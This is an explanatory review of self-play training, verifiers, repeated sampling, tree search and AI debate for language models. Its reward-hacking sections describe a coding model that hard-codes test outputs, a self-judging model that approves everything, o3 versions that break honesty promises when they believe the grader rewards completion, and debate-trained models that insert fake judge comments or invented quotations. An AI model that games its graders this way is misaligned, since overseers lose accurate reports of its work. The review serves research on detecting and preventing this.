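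Their system, R-Diverse, has another model turn each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names for the variables. It compares these programs instead of the wording, keeps a record of all earlier rounds, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 52.6%. Without the record of earlier rounds, it reached 49.6%. Given the 15-round results, R-Diverse appears to have delayed the decline rather than prevented it.

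### Proposers that exploit their reward

Solvers give conflicting answers both to hard questions and to questions that make no sense. A majority vote doesn't show which kind a question is, so a proposer can be rewarded for badly posed problems.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer's own answers became less reliable during training. Depending on the run, 56% to 81% were correct in the first round, but only about 32% to 39% in the last. The proposer's problems also became less varied, mostly between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of repeated wording didn't detect the change. In its test, five rounds of R-Zero raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score only from 38.9% to 39.4%.

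Their remedy bans a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch to keep it from settling on a fixed template. With the 25% ban, the larger model's average rose to 43.8%, and the proposer wrote about twice as many correct problems of suitable difficulty. Compared with ordinary R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 points with the 15% ban and lost 1.8 with the 25% ban.

Proposers can also drift towards trivial problems. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write programs that return their input unchanged, as Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*.

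### Loops that add nothing to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A loop can keep producing new data without producing new patterns that the solver can learn. A million copies of 1 + 1 = 2 and a million random digits both contain almost nothing to learn. Useful data lies between these extremes, and what counts as useful depends on the model's size and how much computation it can use.

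They estimate the amount by training a model on the data and adding up how much better it predicted each piece at the end than at first. In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's three types of problem, the amount fluctuated widely from round to round instead of growing. Induction problems contained much more to learn than the other two types. The measure is new, and as Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge, a pattern can be learnable without being useful for the task.

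They propose three remedies: update the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, increase the model's size or thinking time as the data gets richer, and have the system look for outside information that it can't yet handle. These are mostly research proposals, and the experiments don't test whether a loop that combines all three would keep improving.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler idea, stopping the loop in time. After each round, they train a very small model on that round's problems and answers. If it predicts the next round's data about as easily as the data it was trained on, the loop has stopped producing anything new. In the 15-round run, this signal reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, accuracy averaged 46.3% when training stopped at the signal and 39.0% when it continued.

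The full system, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar examples, averaged 53.6% on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding outside problems that resembled the model's mistakes raised the average to 55.7%.

### Is an exact verifier enough?

When a model trains on answers chosen by majority vote, a mistake that wins the vote becomes more common and is then more likely to win the next one. An exact verifier such as Verus or Lean prevents this by keeping wrong answers out of the training data, but it doesn't supply new kinds of problems. Absolute Zero's decline over 15 rounds suggests that checking answers by running code isn't enough to keep a model improving.

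In Go, the opponent supplies new problems. Dineen and colleagues point out that because the rules determine who wins, a player must play well to remain a challenge. A model that proposes questions, however, can earn its reward without understanding why a question is hard. Even in Go, self-play can leave out important problems. KataGo's games against itself apparently contained too few of the rings of stones that opponents later used to defeat it.

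Formal mathematics is a good test because Lean can check every proof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a solver together with a conjecturer, a proposer that writes theorems, for much longer than earlier work. The two models generated over 6 billion tokens, and training went through the set of target theorems more than 230 times. Both models could still collapse. If the solver makes nearly the same attempt at a theorem every time, it almost always succeeds or almost always fails, which leaves few theorems of medium difficulty for the conjecturer to learn from.

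The paper found three things that help: training the solver with an objective that keeps its attempts varied, showing the conjecturer theorems that the solver hasn't yet proved, and rewarding the conjecturer for the quality of its new theorems. The language model judges that quality itself, in a third role called the guide. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but the guide is an imperfect verifier of whether a theorem is worth practising on.

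In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related theorems. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems that the prover has mastered to their neighbours. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially. If it consists of clusters with few links between them, the conjecturer could spend a very long time in one cluster.

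The number of theorems can grow exponentially without the theorems being interesting. Chen and Li note that conjecturers in practice drift towards theorems that are complicated but not fundamental. For example, a conjecturer could take (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and replace a and b with longer and longer expressions. Lean would accept every proof, but the prover would learn very little. Even with perfect checking, the system therefore needs a separate way to choose its problems. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity and a conjecturer that increases it.

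So far, much of the variety in problems has come from outside the self-play loop: human-written specifications for Wilf and colleagues' solver, a simulated world for Explorer-Zero, and a fixed set of target theorems for the Lean conjecturer. Combining self-play with human-written problems can also work well. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Qwen3-4B reached 43% with Explorer-Zero alone, 50% with human-written tasks alone, and 63% with Explorer-Zero followed by the human-written tasks, though the combined run also trained for longer.

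## How much does search at answer time help, and what if the verifier errs?

Search at answer time can greatly increase the number of problems a language model solves if an exact verifier picks out the correct answers. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy reaches a limit that more search can't raise. Training against such a verifier is even riskier, because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

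### Repeated sampling

The simplest kind of search is to give a model the same problem many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is called the coverage. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the coverage is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, 300 attempts give a coverage of 95%.

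The standard study of repeated sampling is by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They measured coverage over whole sets of problems, as the share with at least one correct attempt:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
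| Pythia 160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are very weak by the standards of late 2026, but the first result was impressive at the time, since the best single-attempt system solved 43% of the same issues. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

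The Pythia result is less impressive than it looks, because only final answers are checked on MATH and some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses. On programming contests, where guessing is much harder, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

The formula also overestimates coverage when applied to an average success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the same data, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give coverage of 96%. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

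This mixture of easy and hard problems means that later gains take many more attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the share of unsolved problems can fall as a power of the number of attempts, n, instead of exponentially. If it falls as 1/√n, for example, each halving takes four times as many attempts as the last.

### Choosing an answer without a verifier

Coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. When nothing can check the answers, the usual substitutes are choosing the most common answer or the one a reward model scores highest. Brown and colleagues found that both methods stop improving after roughly 100 attempts. On MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of these selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

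Bay and Yearick explain that voting levels off because, with enough attempts, the model's most likely answer wins the vote. In the earlier example, the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With 100 attempts, the right answer wins the vote only about one time in ten, and with 1,000 it almost never wins, even though coverage is already 97% after ten attempts.

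Voting helps when the model's mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. In one of Bay and Yearick's tests, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. About 27% of the answers were correct, but the vote was correct on 45% of the problems. In more than half of the problems that voting got right, most attempts failed but no single wrong answer was as common as the right one. Voting stopped improving after about 64 attempts, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising to 88%. So on about 43% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that voting didn't select.

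### When the verifier errs

An imperfect verifier does better than voting, but it creates a ceiling of its own. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 1% and t is 1, this is about one half. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier would accept all 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and it can't tell them apart. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change this ratio. Iyengar multiplies the ratio by the chance of at least one acceptance to get the overall success rate, which gives these figures for the same example:

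| Attempts | Success with an exact verifier | Success when f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

For the first 30 attempts, the flawed verifier is nearly as good as the exact one, so a small trial could easily miss the problem.

The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how the false-accept rate, f, compares with the chance that a sampled answer is correct, p. If p is 1% and f is 0.01%, 99% of accepted answers are correct. If f is 1% and the problem is harder, so that p is 0.1%, only 9% are. Search is most useful on problems where success is rare, but these are also the problems where a given false-accept rate makes the largest share of accepted answers wrong.

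Wrongly rejecting correct answers is usually less serious. A verifier that rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one only doubles the number of attempts needed. When f is above zero, though, t matters as well, and if the two are equal, using the verifier is no better than picking an answer at random. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove for several sampling procedures that the shortfall from ideal performance depends on t − f, and that the gains eventually level off.

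### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They used the ordinary tests from the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program was correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A wrong program that converted every number to an integer still passed the ordinary tests, because they contained only integers.

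Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, however many attempts it makes. This was true of several weaker models compared with GPT-4o.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result on the same tasks. Wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often, with rates from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 5% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, then 78% of the weak model's accepted programs are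 correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Sampling from the weak model until a program passes is therefore still less accurate than taking the strong model's first program, which is correct 90% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even without counting the compute used. Easy tasks get a correct program within the first few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was large enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

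### Dividing the computation

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more attempts, a stronger model or more checking. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, runs a small trial on problems with known answers, estimates the success and error rates, and uses a version of the formula above to choose among these options. On new problems, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

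In one experiment, a language model judged an AI agent's fixes for software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5% of the issues. Requiring the judge's approval lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT therefore used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In a test on mathematics problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so it barely helped. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

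The same limit applies to mixing models, since they tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models on MATH, combining their attempts added 1.6 points, compared with the about 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

### When does tree search beat sampling?

Repeated sampling wastes a lot of work, because one early mistake can ruin a long solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Only 0.6% of complete attempts succeed, so a correct solution takes about 165 attempts, or 1,650 steps, on average. If an exact verifier could judge each step, the model could retry each one until it was right, and the solution would take about 17 steps on average.

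This saving is hard to get for two reasons. The first is the number of branches in the search tree. A chess player typically chooses among about 30 moves, while a language model chooses each token from around 100,000. There are about 10^100 possible 20-token sequences. Most are nonsense, and a program can sample whole steps instead of tokens, but it still explores only a tiny part of the tree.

The other is the lack of a reliable score for each step. In the ten-step example, suppose that at each step the scorer has a 10% chance of discarding every good continuation. A good path then survives all ten steps only 35% of the time. Provers that search in Lean have an advantage because Lean at least rejects every invalid step.

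The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to a language model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, used Monte Carlo tree search to find answers to training questions, trained both the model and the value network on the results, and then repeated the process. The value network guided every step, so its errors directly affected the answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, explains that the model could not improve itself through search because it was hard to train a value network to judge such small steps.

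DeepSeek also gave up on reward models that score each step, because steps were hard to define in general reasoning, it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and the language model learned to exploit the scores. The successful version used reinforcement learning without either method. This was early work by one team, so it doesn't rule out tree search for language.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the problem more directly with two 7-billion-parameter models. Their search generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution it was following, and a trained verifier chose which to keep. They compared its coverage with that of plain sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. With a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, the difference for one of the models on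 MATH was:

| Difficulty | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |

Search did better when each method produced a single solution, but sampling did better with 32, especially on hard problems. Between 77% and 89% of the search's failures happened because the verifier discarded all the good partial solutions at some step. Search also had an advantage in this comparison, because it used extra computation to generate eight candidates for every step it kept. But coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards, which is harder with 32 varied solutions than with one.

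More recently, *DeepSearch* (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search during training to help a model find correct solutions it would otherwise miss. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than training for longer. Searching during training is closer to how AlphaZero uses search, and the final answers in training were easy to check.

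Tree search therefore seems most useful for language models when the computing budget is small or when the steps can be checked reliably. Plain sampling works better when the budget is large and finished answers can be checked exactly. Developers can also use the computation for longer reasoning, which lets a model detect a mistake and backtrack within a single attempt.

### Reward hacking

A verifier's errors do more damage in training than at answer time. Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so p and f stay the same. Training does change the model, making any behaviour that scores well more common, including behaviour that scores well only because the verifier errs. Learning such behaviour is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend.

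Suppose a coding model honestly tries to solve 99% of its problems, and half of those programs pass the tests. For the other 1%, it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which always passes but solves nothing. In each round, the model trains on the programs that passed. The trick passes twice as often as an honest attempt, so its odds, which start at 1:99, double every round. After seven rounds it accounts for more than half of all attempts, and after ten rounds for 91%. By then, the share of programs that pass has risen from about 50% to 96%, while the share that really work has fallen from about 50% to 4%.

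If the model never finds a trick that exploits the verifier's errors, training can't reinforce it. But a more capable model is more likely to find one, and a longer training run gives it more chances.

A model that verifies its own answers can earn reward even more easily, by approving everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and don't use the word *travel*". The reward was the share of requirements that a language model judged the answer to meet. When the model judged its own answers, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its accuracy on a separate exact test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

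An imperfect verifier can still be useful for training. With a separate judge that didn't change during training, the same kind of checklist raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points. When the model judged itself, Dash and colleagues had to keep training the judge on labelled examples and penalise it for approving too much.

### Models that try to please the grader

A model can hack its reward without knowing it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that played a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that. This may even lead it to behave well, for example by not cheating on a test because it expects to get caught.

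Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
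2. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy got documents that said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
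|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Its rate of breaking promises was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. But it mostly kept its promises when it believed the grader cared. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend for harmless coding style choices when they averaged over 14 evaluations, though its strength varied a lot between them.

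The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the project was small and tested a single model with different training.

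The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. A trick that works in only one environment earns no reward in the others, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking wins out if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

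This is awkward for developers, who want varied training to make models more generally capable. A wider range of tasks also doesn't help expose a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader rewards.

### Coding tests as verifiers

Software tests make both kinds of error. They accept wrong programs when they miss a case, like the list with no decimals, and they also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that the problem rules out, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number.

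In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same program. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output would pass on some runs and fail on others. A model that makes hundreds of attempts has many chances to pass such tests by luck.

Mathematics has similar problems. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, note that rule-based checkers can reject an answer equivalent to the expected one, and that superficial features can sway language-model judges. When training penalizes correct answers this way, a model may learn the checker's quirks along with the task.

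Careful human screening doesn't necessarily fix the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues screened by people, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests matter more as models improve, because they may cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

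Even perfect tests would check only part of what people want from code. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones were also harder to read, for example because they ignored naming conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

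A maintainer may turn down a working change because it is hard to maintain or duplicates existing code. Whether a maintainer would merge a change is therefore a better measure of useful software than whether it passes a list of tests, but it is much harder to check automatically. Maintainers can disagree, and a developer who trains a model to satisfy an automated imitation of maintainers' judgment again has an imperfect verifier.

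## Can a search for flaws verify work that cannot be checked directly?

A search for flaws can verify work that cannot be checked directly if it rules out every possible flaw, as an exhaustive search or a proof does. Any other search only makes a hidden flaw less likely. In AI safety, the best-known proposal for using such a search is debate, in which one AI system attacks another's answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. Debate has strong theoretical guarantees, but its benefits in experiments have been modest and have depended heavily on the judge.

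### A million passes and one failure

One failing input refutes the claim that a program works on every input, but one passing input barely supports it. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million and we test it on a million random inputs. The chance that every test passes is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A program that fails on one random input in a million has about a 5% chance of passing three million random tests. If a program passes them all, we can be fairly confident that it fails on less than one random input in a million, but we still don't know that it never fails.

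These figures apply when users' inputs are drawn in the same way as the test inputs. An attacker who knows the bad input can send it every time. KataGo, for example, had a weakness that almost never came up in ordinary games, but an adversary trained to find it won most of the time. A dishonest programmer could also make a program fail on only one 64-bit input. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such inputs, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the fault.

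### Testing, model checking and SAT solving

Engineers have several ways to search for flaws, and a clean result means something different for each:

| Method | What a clean result means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random or property-based testing | Faults are probably rare among inputs like the test inputs | Rare faults, and inputs that an attacker chooses |
| Model checking | The fault can't occur in any reachable state of the model | Differences between the model and the real system |
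| SAT solving with a checked proof | No input that the formula covers breaks the property | Larger inputs, and mistakes in the formula |

In property-based testing, the programmer states a general property that the program should satisfy instead of listing the right answers. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. A tool generates random files, looks for one that breaks the property and tries to shrink it to a simpler failing case. The tool needs no answer key, so the supply of tests is practically unlimited. But the property may be too weak. A "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would pass, even though it compresses nothing.

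Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. Suppose two booking programs share one remaining seat, and each checks that the seat is free before selling it. If both check before either sells, they sell the seat twice. The steps of two programs can interleave in six ways if each program has two steps, and in about 138 billion ways if each has 20. A model checker merges interleavings that lead to the same state, much as a chess program can merge lines that reach the same position. If the checker finds a fault, it reports the steps that cause it.

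A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. To verify a program, an engineer translates "some input breaks the property" into such a list. A solution then gives a failing input. If there is no solution, no input covered by the list breaks the property, and modern solvers can write out a proof of this. Take these four conditions:

1. A or B
2. not A, or B
3. A, or not B
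4. not A, or not B

The first two together force B to be true, and the last two force it to be false, so no solution exists. A separate, much simpler program can check each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the solver, just as nobody has to trust the tactics in Lean.

The proofs can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether we can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. We can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check the colouring almost immediately. The proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. The solver ruled out huge groups of colourings at once, since there are over 10^2355 of them, far too many to try one by one. The proof lets a checker confirm that the solver missed none.

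### Claims as games

Some claims have no simple counterexample. To refute "for every x there is a y", we must find an x and show that no y works for it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka treated such claims as games between a player who defends the claim and a player who attacks it.

The claim that for every whole number x there is a larger whole number y can be played as a game. The attacker picks x, the defender picks y, and the defender wins if y is larger. The defender can always win by answering x + 1. That rule, with the reason it always works, is a proof of the claim. If we reverse the order of the moves, the claim becomes "there is a y larger than every x". The defender now has to move first and always loses to a good attacker. A single game proves little either way, because the loser may have played badly.

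Xu and Lieberherr (2020), in *Learning self-play agents for combinatorial optimization problems*, tried to train AlphaZero-style players on games like this. They call converting a problem into a game Zermelo gamification. In their test problem, a tester throws jars from a ladder to find the highest rung from which a jar survives. The question is how tall a ladder the tester can always handle with a given number of jars and throws. A tester with one jar has to go up rung by rung, but one with seven jars and seven throws can halve the remaining range each time and so handle 2^7 = 128 levels, including the ground.

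In the game, one player proposes a height. The other either argues that it is too tall or claims that one more level is possible. They then play out the throws, with one player choosing the rungs and the other deciding whether each jar breaks.

The players found the optimal strategy for seven jars and seven throws after about 80 training iterations of 25 minutes each, or 33 hours. Xu and Lieberherr estimated that minimax might need only a few seconds. When they fixed the height at 128, the game had just 4,257 states. Training also stopped converging when they used a newer version of their software library, which they suspected had a bug.

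The experiment also revealed a problem with verification by self-play. Once one player is perfect, the other loses whatever it does and has nothing left to learn from. When a claim is true, training can therefore leave the attacker with gaps in its play. Xu and Lieberherr could measure these gaps because they already knew the right moves. For an open question, a defender that wins every game might still lose to an attack that its opponent never learned.

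### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such a game to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents train by self-play.

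In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places. This works if, as they put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

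A judge that can only do quick checks can handle questions in NP by checking a finished answer. In theory, a debate between optimal debaters lets the same judge handle any question in PSPACE, the class that includes Hex. The proof uses the logical game. We can write any PSPACE question as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move...", with a quick check at the end. The debaters choose the moves, and the judge does the check.

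Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She also has to give a count for each half, and says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. The second count should be 73, so Bob challenges it and Alice has to split that half in turn. However she splits it, at least one of the new counts is wrong. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a thousand numbers.

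The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy for debates with human judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could judge, while in the prime-counting debate they go into detail only where they disagree.

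Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. In each debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they chose with Monte Carlo tree search. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. These results are encouraging, but neither player could lie about a pixel, and real debaters can make false statements.

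### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, a serious weakness of debates that break a claim into smaller ones. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so that one claim is false but neither side can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with factoring. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test shows her and the other debater, Bob, that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, and Alice divides the chosen range into ten again each time, he has about one chance in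 a million of still being in a range that contains a factor after six rounds.

Bob could win here if the rules let him present the fast test himself, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The example also weakens the reply to Wentworth that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out, because nobody can find the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

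In their alternative, prover–estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part.
4. In each round, Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right. A human judges the last claim.

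With ten ranges and one hidden flaw, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so she gains very little from her dishonest argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can match any dishonest prover on average, using computation comparable to Alice's. For an honest Alice to win, her argument also has to be stable, so that small errors about its parts can't change the conclusion much. "Most studies support this drug" is fairly stable if two thirds of them do. A proof with 100 essential steps is not stable, because if Bob gives each step an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance, and Alice gains little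 by challenging any one step. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical claims.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

### Training with an AI judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested debate on mathematics problems with known answers. One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, read both sides and judged whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic got the rest. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the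 results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in nearly every solution. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers produced 77.3% accuracy. The critic's main benefit was stability, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

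The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the stronger judge.

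*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge, without training any of the models. It compared debates with a setup in which the solver defended its answer unopposed. A critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, where a critic made no clear difference, it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. This may explain why the critic didn't help, but five pairs are too few to be confident. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single round of looking for flaws provided most of the benefit.

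### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

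Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

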